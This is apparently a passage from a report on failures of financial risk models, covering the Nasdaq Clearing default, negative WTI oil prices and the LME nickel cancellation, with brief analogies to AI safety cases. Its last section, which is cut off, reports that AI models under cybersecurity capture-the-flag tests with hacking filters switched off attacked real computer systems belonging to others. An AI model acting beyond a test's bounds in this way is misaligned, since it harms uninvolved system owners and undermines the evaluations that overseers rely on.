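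*Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*, also on Risk.net, suggests that the small number of bidders may have turned a modest margin breach into a huge loss. With only four bidders, each can ask for more money with little fear of being undercut. In its defence, Nasdaq said it wanted to avoid extreme market movements and had chosen members likely to be able to bid on a significant part of the position. The concern about market movements is fair, because everyone invited learns that a large seller is in trouble, and the losing bidders can trade on that knowledge. Nasdaq did not publish the bids, so outsiders cannot tell how much a wider auction would have saved.

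Waiting might also have helped. Varma criticises CCPs for selling defaulted positions too quickly, and cites a US default, also on power price gaps, in which the CCP abandoned an auction because the prices on offer were more than six times the portfolio's actual losses. After Lehman failed, CCPs could hedge its positions first and hold auctions over several weeks. But Aas's position would have been harder to hedge and riskier to keep, because it was a single bet in a small market, while Lehman's portfolio was fairly balanced and in a much larger one.

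### Who paid

Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7m of the €114m. The other €107m came from the commodities default fund, about two-thirds of the €166m it held. Nasdaq gave the surviving members until 17 September to replace the fund's loss by paying in about 68.2% of their previous contributions, and all of them did. Statkraft, the Norwegian state power company, paid €5m, according to its *EUR 5m to default fund* (2018). Some of the other members were municipalities or municipally owned companies.

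The members eventually recovered most of this money. Nasdaq paid them about €20m, and Aas agreed to liquidate his estate to repay his creditors. Nasdaq put the members' final losses at SEK 250m to SEK 350m, or roughly €24m to €33m at the exchange rate of the time.

Nasdaq told Reuters that the default had shown that improvements were possible but also "that our system worked", Buli reports. The system worked in that the market stayed open and Nasdaq never used its further layers of capital. The loss doesn't prove that the fund was too small, since Aas may have been one of the members whose failure it was designed to survive. But it left only about €59m in the fund until the other members paid, and they were covering the loss of a trader whose risk they could not control.

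### The regulator's findings

In January 2021 the Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, gave Nasdaq Clearing a warning and a fine of SEK 300m. Its decision, *Varning och sanktionsavgift* (2021), deals mainly with how Nasdaq admitted and checked its members and how it handled the default.

Nasdaq required the same fixed minimum capital from every member in a category, however large their positions, and set no limit on their exposure. It checked their finances once a year, using their annual accounts. Aas was the only private individual among the members, which was allowed only because the rules didn't say a member had to be a company. These findings help explain how one person could build up a position he couldn't afford and Nasdaq couldn't easily sell.

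Finansinspektionen also objected that Nasdaq had announced it had closed out the portfolio after the auction, but kept Aas's contracts and the offsetting ones until June 2019. Under Nasdaq's own rules, the assumed closeout period for most of these contracts was two to four days. Nasdaq argued that the two sets matched so well that no risk remained. The administrative court accepted that they would have cancelled out if Nasdaq had held them until they expired, the last of them in 2027, but found that their values could still diverge before then.

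Another finding was that Nasdaq had made a currency mistake in 2015. Electricity certificates had changed from euros to Swedish kronor, and Nasdaq had failed to convert them back when it offset them against power contracts in euros. On 26 November 2018, the day it reported the mistake, Nasdaq was collecting about €50m too little margin, €42m of it from one member. Some news reports linked this to Aas's default, but Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established any such link.

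Finansinspektionen had examined the margin model, liquidation costs and related matters in a separate case, which it closed in May 2021, so the fine was not a penalty for the correlation assumption. Its *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) reports deficiencies in the margin calculations and the size of the default fund, but Finansinspektionen imposed no sanction for them because Nasdaq had submitted a plan to correct them.

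Nasdaq appealed against the fine, arguing in part that Finansinspektionen had looked at its membership requirements in earlier annual reviews, including one in 2018, and had found no breach. Finansinspektionen replied that those reviews were limited in scope and did not settle whether Nasdaq complied with the law. The administrative court agreed with the regulator and upheld the fine in December 2021. The ruling makes legal sense, but it means that a clean annual review had given members little evidence about whether the requirements were adequate. The appeal court, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), upheld the warning but found the fine disproportionate and reduced it to SEK 250m. In October 2023, Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court declined to hear a further appeal.

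### What Nasdaq changed

Within days of the default, Nasdaq raised its margins, including those for positions on the gap between prices, and hired an outside firm to help validate its models. By November 2018 it had raised its confidence level for commodities from 99.2% to 99.5%. It also added SEK 200m (about €19m) of its own money, to be used before the members' contributions. This was originally for 90 days, but in December Nasdaq extended it until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018). The extra capital gives Nasdaq a stronger reason to avoid another such loss, though it would have covered only about a sixth of this one.

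The changes to membership took longer. Nasdaq introduced exposure limits and a minimum credit standard, raised the capital requirement for some categories of member, and began collecting financial data every quarter, or every month from riskier members. It stopped accepting private individuals in September 2019. The exposure limits may matter more than the higher margins, because they restrict how much a member can lose even when prices move in a way that Nasdaq's model does not account for.

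## Negative oil prices in April 2020

On 20 April 2020, American crude oil for delivery in May settled at −$37.63 a barrel. Many models and computer systems could not represent a negative price. By contrast, Nasdaq could have accounted for the price move that ruined Einar Aas by putting a larger number into its existing model.

The contract was the West Texas Intermediate (WTI) future, which trades on CME Group's New York exchange and clears through the group's clearing house, CME Clearing. It had traded since 1983, and its price had never fallen below zero.

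### Why oil can cost less than nothing

Under a WTI contract, the seller must deliver 1,000 barrels of oil at Cushing, a pipeline and storage hub in Oklahoma, and the buyer must take them. Most traders don't want the oil, so they close their positions before trading ends. Trading in the May contract ended on 21 April. Any buyer who still held a contract after that needed somewhere to put the oil.

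Oil storage space was short that spring. The pandemic had cut demand, and the main exporting countries had agreed to cut production, but not until 1 May. The CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020) puts the tanks at Cushing at about 76% full on 17 April, up from about 50% in mid-March. Some press reports said companies had already reserved most or all of the remaining space.

For someone who plans to store a barrel and sell it a month later, its value today is roughly

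value today = price for delivery next month − cost of storage until then

The price of oil for immediate delivery is negative if storing the oil costs more than it will later sell for. On 20 April the June contract settled at about $20.43, so the May price implied that a month's storage was worth $58.06 a barrel, up from $6.76 on the previous trading day. A trader with an empty tank could have earned that $58 by taking oil in May and selling it for June delivery. The size of that profit suggests that few traders had a tank available at a day's notice.

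Forced selling probably made the fall worse. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, divide traders into those who can take delivery and those who must get out first. If too many of the second group hold contracts to buy, they have to sell to the first group at whatever price it offers. The observed price is then a weighted average:

observed price = (1 − ε) × price without forced sales + ε × price to forced sellers

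Here ε is the net position of the traders who must close their positions, as a share of all open contracts. The price to forced sellers depends partly on the observed price, so a fall can lead to further falls. The observed price can go negative even when the price without forced sales is positive. Traders began 20 April with 108,593 open contracts, about 69% more than usual at that stage, and ended it with 13,044. But Zimbidis and Sircar acknowledge that these totals don't show how many of the sellers were forced to sell.

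Bank of China was one of the sellers that had to close their positions. It had bought WTI futures to back an investment product for retail customers, and it placed orders to sell them within a few cents of the day's settlement price, whatever that turned out to be. When buyers for such orders ran out, the bank had to sell the rest on the open market near the end of the session. *Negative oil prices put spotlight on investors*, an article on Risk.net, estimates that sellers caught in this way held only about 10,000 contracts. Between 2.08 and 2.28 that afternoon, the price fell from zero to −$39.55.

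The CFTC's staff described these conditions but did not identify a root cause or address whether anyone had manipulated the price. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called their work "incomplete and inadequate" for that reason. The cause matters for preventing a repeat, but it did not affect what traders owed that evening, because CME settled the day's gains and losses at −$37.63 regardless. The May contract was back above zero within six hours and expired the next day at $10.01.

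### A warning level that the price jumped over

CME had been preparing for negative prices for more than two weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April | CME marks WTI contracts as potentially able to trade below zero |
| 8 April | CME Clearing publishes a plan for changing its option models |
| 13 and 15 April | CME invites firms to test negative prices in their own systems |
| 17 April | The May contract settles at $18.27 |
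| 20 April | The May contract settles at −$37.63 |
| 21 April | CME Clearing announces the change of option model |
| 22 April | The new model takes effect after trading ends |
| 31 August | CME Clearing returns to its old models |

CME Clearing (2020) assured its members in a notice on 8 April that it had "a tested plan" in case prices kept falling towards zero "in the coming months". If WTI for any month settled between $8 and $11, CME Clearing might replace its option model with one that allows negative prices. If WTI settled below $8, CME Clearing would definitely switch models from the next trade date, with one day's notice.

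The band between $8 and $11 could give a warning only if the price settled there on the way down. On Friday 17 April the May contract settled more than $7 above the band, and on Monday, at the next settlement, it was more than $45 below the band. CME had foreseen that prices could become negative, but its choice of $11 assumed a limit on how far oil could fall in one day. If the price had fallen by $2 or $3 a day, the band would have given several days' warning.

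AI developers take a similar risk when they wait for a model to reach a warning threshold before strengthening safeguards. A model that improves on its predecessor as much as Claude Mythos Preview did could pass both the threshold and the dangerous level of capability beyond it in a single step.

CME also switched pricing models a day later than it had planned. The next trade date after the negative settlement was 21 April. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) announced the change that day, but it took effect with the margin calculation at the end of trading on 22 April, after the May contract had expired.

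### No percentage fall is large enough

Analysts often express price shocks as percentages, because a $5 move matters more when oil costs $20 than when it costs $100. But any fall of less than 100% leaves a positive price. From $18.27, a fall of 90% leaves $1.83, and a fall of 99.9% leaves about 2 cents. A list of scenarios could therefore include every percentage fall up to 100% and still omit what happened on 20 April, when the price fell by $55.90, or 306%, to −$37.63.

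An analyst could enter a 306% price fall in a spreadsheet, but only by no longer treating 100% as a total loss. Many models do not allow such a fall at all, because they work with the logarithm of the price. In these models, a shock of size r changes the price from F to F × eʳ, which is positive for every r. Even an absurdly severe shock of −10 would leave oil at just under a tenth of a cent.

As in the coffee example, a quantity went outside its assumed range. But here there was no limit to raise, because the form of the model ruled out prices below zero.

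Shocks measured in dollars have no such floor, so a fall of $20 takes oil from $18.27 to −$1.73. CME sets margin on futures in dollars per contract, so that part of its system could represent a negative price, but margins could still be far too small. The broker Interactive Brokers, for example, normally required $8,462.50 for a similar contract on 1,000 barrels, while anyone who held one from Friday's settlement to Monday's lost $55,900. For futures, then, much of the damage resulted from the ordinary error of choosing too small a shock.

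Other energy prices had also gone negative before. The CFTC's staff point to European electricity in May 2019 and natural gas in West Texas in March 2019. In both cases supply exceeded what people could use or pipelines could carry, much as the supply of oil exceeded the available storage at Cushing. An analyst who looked only at WTI's history would have found no negative prices in 37 years.

### Two formulas for the price of an option

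The floor at zero is easiest to see in option pricing. An option to buy is a *call*, and an option to sell is a *put*. The standard formula for a call on a future, which Fischer Black published in 1976, is as follows if interest is ignored:

C = F × N(d₁) − K × N(d₂)

d₁ = ln(F/K) / (σ√T) + σ√T/2, and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

F is the futures price, K is the strike and T is the time to expiry in years. The volatility σ measures how much the price varies in a year, relative to its level. N(x) is the probability that a variable with a standard normal distribution (the usual bell curve) falls below x. The formula uses ln(F/K), the logarithm of the futures price divided by the strike. If F is negative and K is positive, the logarithm is undefined and the formula gives no answer.

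CME switched to an older formula, from the doctoral thesis of the French mathematician Louis Bachelier in 1900. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, explain that Bachelier's volatility measures changes in dollars where Black's measures relative changes. The formula for a call, again without interest, is

C = (F − K) × N(d) + s × n(d), where d = (F − K)/s

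Here s is the standard deviation of the price at expiry, in dollars, and n(d) is the height of the bell curve at d. The price or the strike can be negative because the formula subtracts one from the other and never takes a logarithm.

Suppose the futures price is −$5, the strike is zero and s is $10. Then d is −0.5, N(d) is 0.3085 and n(d) is 0.3521, so

C = −5 × 0.3085 + 10 × 0.3521 ≈ 1.98

The call is worth about $1.98 a barrel even though the oil price is negative, because there is a 31% chance that the price will be above zero at expiry.

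The formula also determines how large a calculated loss can be. Someone who sells a put with a strike of $10 promises to buy oil at $10 a barrel. Black's formula assumes that the price cannot fall below zero, so it limits the seller's loss to $10 a barrel. At −$37.63, the seller would lose $47.63. Making the scenarios more severe does not remove this limit. CME Clearing's *Performance Bond Requirements* (2020), issued on the day it announced the switch, raised the volatility range in SPAN's scenarios from 40% to 50% for the nearest month's crude oil. Under Black's formula, even a range of 5,000% would leave the put seller's worst loss at $10.

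For decades the choice of formula hardly seemed to matter. Choi and colleagues show that when the strike equals the current price, both formulas value an option at about 0.4 × σ × F × √T, or about $2.08 with oil at $60, a volatility of 30% and a month to expiry. Comparing the formulas on such options in ordinary years would have shown almost no difference, so a good record at $60 was no evidence about which would work near zero.

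Bachelier's formula allows negative prices but does not make them likely. If daily price moves had a standard deviation of $5, the fall on 20 April would have been 11 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. A CCP that had always used the formula would still have needed someone to choose a scenario that severe.

Choi and colleagues also describe a compromise that adds a fixed amount to every price before taking the logarithm. With $20 added, the model would work only for prices above −$20, so it would have failed in the middle of the afternoon on 20 April, when the price fell below that level. The plain Bachelier formula is also flawed, because it uses the same volatility for every strike, while market prices imply volatilities that differ between strikes. *The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market* (2025) extends the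 formula, and the extended model closely fits WTI option prices from the months when CME used Bachelier.

### A broker that could not display the price

The best-documented failures happened outside the clearing house. Interactive Brokers did not let customers hold the physical WTI contract close to settlement, but some customers held cash-settled versions, which pay out based on the same price without any delivery of oil.

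According to the CFTC's order *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the firm's data system rejected negative prices as errors, so customers could not see them. Customers also could not enter orders at negative prices or sell their positions once the price had fallen below zero. The system that valued their accounts did not receive the negative prices either, so it overstated what customers had and did not close out positions that it would normally have closed.

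A second fault was in the margin calculation. To open a position, a customer had to have the lesser of two amounts:

required margin = min(value of the contract, $8,462.50)

The cap was safe if the price could not fall below zero, because a buyer could then lose no more than the contract was worth. Under the cap, the firm required less money as the price fell and oil became more dangerous to hold. At $2 a barrel, a contract on 1,000 barrels required only $2,000, and by settlement its buyer had lost $39,630. Customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the firm's usual margin would have allowed. The assumption that oil would not go below zero was built into a line of code about something else, and nobody had listed it where a reviewer could challenge it.

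Interactive Brokers paid the clearing houses in full on its customers' behalf and at first put its loss at about $88m. Its founder, Thomas Peterffy, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that it was "a US$113 million mistake on our part". The final figure was about $104m, according to FinanceFeeds' *Interactive Brokers reports $103m in expenses due to compensations to customers*. That included compensation for customers who could not close their positions while the price was negative.

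The CFTC found that Interactive Brokers had failed to supervise its systems diligently, although CME had warned it. The CFTC ordered a penalty of $1.75m and restitution of $82.57m, which the firm had already paid to 272 customers. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Bank of China's "crude oil treasure"

Bank of China's product, Yuan You Bao, was supposed to be much safer than ordinary futures trading because customers paid the full price of the oil in advance and did not borrow. Argus' *Bank of China fined for losses after negative WTI price* (2020) reports that the bank's system was also meant to close a position automatically once the customer's margin fell below 20%, but that this mechanism failed.

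Because customers had paid the full price, it appeared that they could lose no more than they had put in. *Bank of China Must Bear Bulk of Losses From Its Oil Treasure* (Liao, 2021) reports that more than 60,000 customers lost 4.2 billion yuan of their own money and that the bank said they owed it another 5.8 billion. The total was about 2.4 times the money of their own that they had lost. One investor told Caixin (*A Bitter, $1.4 Billion Lesson on Commodity Price Speculation*, 2020) that he had lost his entire 50,000 yuan and still owed the bank more.

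China's banking regulator fined the bank 50.5 million yuan (about $7.7m). *Bank of China Fined $7.7 Million After Crude Futures Carnage* (Tang, 2020) reports that the regulator's reasons included a failure to stress-test the product. But a conventional stress test might not have helped. The product would have passed every scenario in which oil falls by up to 100%, because the money the customer has paid in covers the whole loss. A reverse stress test would have been more useful, because staff would have had to ask what could make a fully paid position lose more than its price, and the only possible answer is a price below zero.

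A court in Nanjing ruled in December 2020 that the bank had not considered negative prices when designing the product. The court ordered the bank to bear all losses beyond the customers' original investment and to repay 20% of that investment.

Some investors wanted the bank to settle their contracts at the price of 15 April, when they believed CME had announced that oil could trade below zero. In Caixin's *BOC Proposes Settlements With Investors Who Lost Big on Oil Futures* (2020), one investor argued that this had turned a product with limited losses into one with unlimited losses, so the bank should have reassessed its customers and signed new contracts. Prices could have gone negative before the notice, but the bank had much less excuse for ignoring that possibility afterwards. Its assumption that prices would stay above zero may also have hurt other traders, because its sales to close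 the product's positions added to the downward pressure on the price that afternoon.

### Was CME ready?

The clearing house itself kept operating. On 15 April, in *Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020), CME had told its members that its systems would "continue to function normally" if prices went negative. It already cleared contracts on the difference between two oil prices, which is often negative. In *CME Clearing's Margining Practices* (2020), CME Group says that it ran only its usual settlement cycles during the pandemic and needed no new rules or procedures.

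Four of CME's largest members were less satisfied, and criticised the timing of the model change in *CME was ill-prepared for negative oil prices, FCMs say*, another Risk.net article (FCMs are the American firms that handle customers' futures trades). Some added that CME had been late in sending the file they needed to calculate margin under the new model, which exposed them to undue risk. Without that file, a firm cannot be sure how much to collect from its customers, but it must pay the clearing house regardless.

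These accounts are compatible, because CME's plan worked for its own systems and the clearing firms complained about what they received and when. A test inside the clearing house could not show whether dozens of other firms would be ready the same evening.

CME's figures on margin coverage do not settle the dispute, because they cover periods that end about three weeks before oil went negative. CME reports that margin was sufficient in 99.97% of cases for its futures and options over the 12 months to the end of March 2020. *Observations on CoVid's impact to Margin, Processing, Operational Health in Cleared Derivatives* (Betsill, 2020), by the company's chief risk officer, gives a similar figure of 99.92% for the first quarter of 2020.

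CME also defended the price itself, telling Fox Business that WTI reflected falling demand, oversupply and full tanks (*CME Group preparing for possibility negative oil prices persist*). That is a fair description of the spring as a whole, but it does not explain why a barrel was worth −$37.63 on Monday afternoon and $10.01 on Tuesday.

### What twelve days of foresight achieved

Because CME had considered negative prices by 8 April, it had a replacement formula ready, its exchange could process trades at prices below zero, and every member had a written warning. Without that work, the exchange might have had to halt trading or invent a settlement price, and the dispute would have been about whether the trades were valid.

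CME's foresight helped everyone else much less. Interactive Brokers had begun testing its changes for negative prices before 20 April but had not put them into use. It fixed the main faults by 22 April, which suggests that little work remained and that the firm had lacked a deadline. CME had invited firms "wishing to test" to do so, but it could have asked every firm to confirm by a fixed date that its systems accepted a negative price.

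The 8 April plan also covered only options. The losses at Interactive Brokers and Bank of China came from futures and products based on them, where more collateral and working software were needed. Changing the option model would not have prevented these losses.

An earlier switch would still have been reasonable. The two formulas can give considerably different results away from the current price, so switching changes the margin on many positions, and that is better done on a quiet day than two days after a record fall. CME chose to wait for evidence that prices were approaching zero, but that evidence came only as prices went negative.

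On 31 August, CME Clearing returned every product that had moved to Bachelier's formula to its previous model (*Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020). Oil options went back to a formula in which the oil price cannot fall below zero, so their users again depended on CME to notice in time if prices might turn negative.

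## Cancelled nickel trades in March 2022

On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) doubled in about five hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange then stopped trading and cancelled all of that day's nickel trades. Swift and Bright (2023), the High Court judges who reviewed the decision in *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor*, put the value of the cancelled trades at about $12bn. When the price of oil fell below zero in 2020, by contrast, traders disputed the price but still had to settle at it.

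### How the price doubled overnight

Every trade on the LME goes through its sister company LME Clear, a CCP. The most active nickel contract is for delivery in three months. Nickel producers often sell such contracts to protect themselves against falling prices. A trader who has sold without owning an offsetting contract to buy is *short* and loses money when the price rises.

Metal prices rose after Russia, a large nickel producer, invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Traders who were short faced growing margin calls, and some bought nickel contracts to close their positions. Their buying raised the price, which led to larger margin calls and more buying, a cycle traders call a *short squeeze*. The consultancy Oliver Wyman reconstructed the squeeze in a review published with the London Metal Exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023).

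| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, close | $27,112 | |
| 7 March, 01:00 | Just under $30,000 | Trading opens after the weekend |
| 7 March, 07:00 | Just over $36,000 | |
| 7 March, 19:00 | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes |
| 8 March, 04:49 | $60,000 | Staff switch off automatic price controls |
| 8 March, 05:44 | $70,000 | |
| 8 March, 06:08 | $101,365 | Peak |
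| 8 March, 06:33 | $80,010 | |
| 8 March, 08:15 | About $80,000 | The LME suspends trading |
| 8 March, 12:05 | None | The LME cancels the day's trades |

By the last morning almost nobody was willing to sell. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally about $15 a tonne, reached $5,500. On 7 March traders closed short positions of nearly 11,500 lots, each of six tonnes, and the price rose 69%. On 8 March they closed only about 1,400, yet the price doubled. The Reuters columnist Andy Home (2023) points out that two buyers kept buying as the price rose to $100,000. When both stopped buying, it fell to about $80,000 within seven minutes.

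Modelling a larger price shock would have dealt with part of the problem. In 2021 initial margin averaged 7.6% of the nickel price. The largest one-day rise in the previous twenty years was 14%, and a regulatory stress test that LME Clear completed in 2019 assumed a 23% move in nickel over five trading days. A price model could have used 69% instead, so choosing too small a shock was an ordinary error, though few people would have defended the larger number beforehand. But no price shock could represent short positions that the exchange could not see, or the exchange's own decision to cancel trades.

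### The margin call that LME Clear never made

Members paid LME Clear nearly $16bn in margin for 4 and 7 March. Four members missed the 9 am deadline on 7 March, and two clearing members said they were out of cash. At 07:24 the next morning, LME Clear's head of market risk circulated a calculation showing that, at a nickel price of about $80,000, members would owe another $19.75bn by 9 am. The LME expected at least five members to default, and its chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, thought at least four more were at risk.

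Under the default waterfall, surviving members would have had to cover much of any loss beyond the defaulters' collateral. LME Clear would also have had to close out a defaulter's short position by buying nickel in a market with hardly any sellers, which would have added to the squeeze. Home reports that LME Clear's head, Adrian Farnham, spoke of a potential "death spiral".

After suspending trading, the executives considered four options:

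1. Let the morning's trades stand and calculate margin at the morning's prices.
2. Let them stand but calculate margin at the previous day's closing price, which would have required only about $750m more.
3. Let them stand at adjusted prices.
4. Cancel them.

They rejected the first option because they thought the prices were meaningless and feared defaults. Farnham rejected the second because nobody knew what nickel was worth that morning, so LME Clear might have held too little collateral. He also thought that even the smaller margin calls might cause defaults. The third seemed unfair, since buyers and sellers might never have agreed to the adjusted prices. Chamberlain chose to cancel all nickel trades from midnight onwards because he thought the market had last been orderly at the close on 7 March.

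### Short positions outside the exchange

Many of the largest short positions were wholly or partly in private contracts between members and their clients, known as *over-the-counter* (OTC) contracts. Suppose a smelter sells 60,000 tonnes of nickel for future delivery under private contracts with twelve banks. Each bank agrees to buy 5,000 tonnes and hedges by selling 5,000 tonnes on the LME. The exchange sees twelve short positions of 5,000 tonnes each, all far below the 36,000 tonnes above which it had the right to question the holder.

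If nickel then rises by $20,000 a tonne, each bank loses $100m on the exchange and gains $100m on its private contract. But the smelter has to pay those gains, which total $1.2bn. If it can't, all twelve banks lose their hedge at once and have a reason to buy nickel. A default fund designed to survive the failure of two members may be too small if one client's default can weaken twelve members. A stress test based on prices and members' positions on the exchange would miss this link, however large its price shocks.

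Oliver Wyman found one client whose positions really were spread over twelve members. Of the ten largest short positions, three were entirely in private contracts, five were partly so, and only two were entirely on the exchange. Four traders were each short between 78,000 and 144,000 tonnes, while the LME's warehouses held about 80,000 tonnes. When the exchange's managers looked into some large positions, they assumed that the part they could see was the whole position.

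The hidden positions then affected the visible price. Two clients alone missed private margin payments of more than $2bn on 7 and 8 March. Nearly three-quarters of members' buying for their own accounts came from firms whose clients had missed payments of at least $10m.

The exchange could have found out more. Bloomberg had reported on 14 February that the Chinese producer Tsingshan had a large short position, and the exchange had the right to ask members about large net positions but did not routinely do so. It concentrated on positions for a single delivery date because it was worried about a danger it already knew of, that traders would corner the supply for that date.

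### A hedge with one side cancelled

Suppose Rossi, a metal dealer, agrees on the morning of 8 March to buy 60 tonnes of nickel from a client for $90,000 a tonne, under a private contract for delivery in three months. She immediately sells 60 tonnes on the LME at $91,000. If P is the price of nickel later on, her total profit is

60 × (P − 90,000) + 60 × (91,000 − P) = $60,000

The later price drops out of the sum, so Rossi makes $60,000 whatever happens to nickel. Then the LME cancels her sale. Its notice applied to trades on its electronic system and in its telephone market, but not to private contracts, so she still has to buy at $90,000. Her result is now

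60 × (P − 90,000)

If nickel is at $40,000 when she can next sell, she loses $3m. The cancelled sale would have earned her $3.06m.

A stress test that changes only P would report a profit of $60,000 every time, even with nickel at zero or at $1m a tonne. To find the loss, Rossi needs another variable, c, which is 1 if the exchange cancels her sale and 0 if it does not:

result = 60 × (P − 90,000) + (1 − c) × 60 × (91,000 − P)

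Once the model includes c, she can use ordinary price scenarios again to work out how much she could lose if c is 1. The probability that c is 1 would be much harder to estimate, because it depends on what a few executives decide in an emergency. It also depends on the price, since an exchange is most likely to cancel trades after an extreme move, when hedges matter most.

The nickel case resembles the coffee example in which a court stops the CCP from offsetting Ortiz's loss with his gain, except that nobody changed the rules for nickel. The LME's rulebook already stated that the exchange "may cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considered this appropriate. Traders could have read about this outcome in advance, but a model made only of prices could not represent it.

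An AI safety case that relies on the developer's power to withdraw a model needs a similar variable. If a hospital depends on the model to check prescriptions, withdrawing it to prevent one kind of harm may cause another.

### What the courts decided

The hedge fund Elliott Associates claimed that the cancellation had cost it $456m in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed $15m. Neither objected to the suspension of trading, but both argued that the exchange had no power to cancel trades in these circumstances and had protected some traders from their own bad decisions at the expense of others. The exchange had heard from members worried about margin calls, but had not consulted those who would lose from a cancellation. Elliott and Jane Street also argued that a short squeeze was a rational explanation for the price, so the market had not been disorderly.

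The High Court rejected their claims in November 2023. No law or LME rule defined an orderly market, and Swift and Bright held that Chamberlain could reasonably call this one disorderly because supply and demand for physical nickel did not explain the price. They accepted that the decision was urgent, since members close to default could still trade other metals. They also stressed that Elliott and Jane Street were sophisticated firms that had agreed to the LME's rules. In their view, the exchange was entitled to consider the risk of defaults because defaults would have harmed the whole market.

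Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024, as Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) reports. Unlike the High Court, the Court of Appeal found that Elliott's agreed trades were property even though they had not finished clearing, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. But Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that this property had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel. On this reasoning, the possibility of cancellation was part of each trade from the beginning, much as c is part of Rossi's result.

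Traders who had relied on their trades were not reassured. After the first ruling, Elliott complained of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Transtrend, a Dutch fund manager, closed all its LME positions and left the exchange (FIA, *LME nickel futures bouncing back*).

The rulings settle whether the exchange acted lawfully, but it is harder to say whether it prevented a chain of defaults. The late payments and the members without cash make the danger credible, and $19.75bn was more than members had paid for the previous two trading days together. The best argument against cancellation is that the second option would have required about 4% as much. Farnham objected that the 7 March closing price might no longer be right, yet LME Clear kept using that price for all the older positions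 that remained. His caution had some basis, because cancelling removed the additional risk from new trades at wildly different prices. But the executives chose between two uncertain dangers, and nobody can now observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

The cancellation also weakens LME Clear's record as evidence that its safeguards work. Members met all their margin calls for 7 March within 24 hours, but LME Clear never asked for the $19.75bn, so the record doesn't show whether members could have paid it.

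### Price controls that staff switched off

In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, fined the LME £9.2m. The fine was the FCA's first against an exchange, and would have been £13.2m if the LME had not settled early. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) covers the exchange's controls before it suspended trading, not whether it should have cancelled the trades.

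The LME had automatic *price bands*, which rejected orders too far from a reference price. Two people in Hong Kong usually watched the market overnight. The exchange had trained them to look for technical faults and mistaken orders, but not to treat an extreme price move as a possible sign of disorder. When the bands began to reject orders that traders meant to place, the staff first widened them and then, at 04:49 on 8 March, switched them off. Over the next 79 minutes the price rose from $60,000 to its peak. Senior managers did not learn that the bands were off until about a day later.

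The FCA and the High Court differ on how much this mattered. The judges concluded that the bands would have made no real difference, because the LME would accept a trade outside them once the traders confirmed that it was intentional. The FCA concluded that the price could not have risen so fast if the bands had been working as designed. Both conclusions can be right, since the judges were considering how staff used the bands in practice.

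Staff had also switched off the bands during volatile periods in the tin and copper markets in 2021, and an internal report that October warned of the risks. The bands were unreliable protection against price spikes because staff tended to switch them off when prices spiked.

### Which changes limit the outcomes

Nickel trading resumed on 16 March 2022 with daily price limits (Desai, 2022). By January 2023, when Oliver Wyman published its review, the limit was 15% above or below the previous day's price. Under that limit, nickel would need at least nine trading days to rise from $30,000 to more than $100,000, because 30,000 × 1.15⁸ is about $91,800 and 30,000 × 1.15⁹ is about $105,500.

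The 15% daily price limit restricts the outcomes themselves. A trader who is short 1,000 tonnes at $30,000 a tonne can lose at most $4.5m on the exchange in one day, whether the cause is a war, a hidden position or something nobody has thought of. The physical limit on a civil reactor gives similar protection, but staff cannot switch it off as they can a price limit.

The limit can hold the exchange's price below what buyers would pay. If nickel suddenly became worth $50,000, the exchange's price would take four days to reach that level from $30,000. In the meantime, few people would sell at the lower price, so traders who were short might be unable to close their positions, and LME Clear might be unable to close out a defaulter's position. The limit can therefore reduce daily losses but lengthen the close-out period, which initial margin has to cover. Some market participants told Oliver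 Wyman that nickel would have reached the same price with a limit, only more slowly. The consensus was that even this would have been better, because firms would have had time to find cash and sellers.

The LME now also receives weekly reports of OTC positions. These provide a quantity that its risk model lacked, though they do not limit anyone's losses. Its staff can now write a scenario in which one client fails to pay several members. The FCA has separately introduced reforms to deal with the risks that large OTC positions pose to exchanges.

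Oliver Wyman also recommended developing scenarios for extreme events and rehearsing responses to them, which would lengthen the list of failure scenarios. It recommended tighter limits on how much one trader can hold too, which would restrict the possible outcomes. The existing regulatory limit for most nickel contracts was about 480,000 tonnes, far above any position in March 2022.

The consultancy also suggested reviewing whether initial margin and extra charges for concentrated positions were large enough compared with the default fund. Raising margin would mostly increase a number in the existing model. Another suggestion, to limit a member's total margin requirement relative to its capital and available cash, would restrict how much risk a weak member could take on.

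None of these changes removes the exchange's power to cancel trades. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, said in its response to Oliver Wyman's review that its members wanted more transparent rules on when an exchange can use that power. Such rules would help a trader like Rossi judge when c is likely to be 1, but she would still need c in her model.

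## Intrusions by AI models under test in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real computer systems belonging to other people. Developers run these tests to find out how much harm a model could do, and safety cases rely on the results, but in these cases the tests themselves caused harm.

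In a common test called *capture the flag*, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, because they want to measure everything it can do.

### Five disclosures

| Disclosed | Test | Activity | Discovery | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
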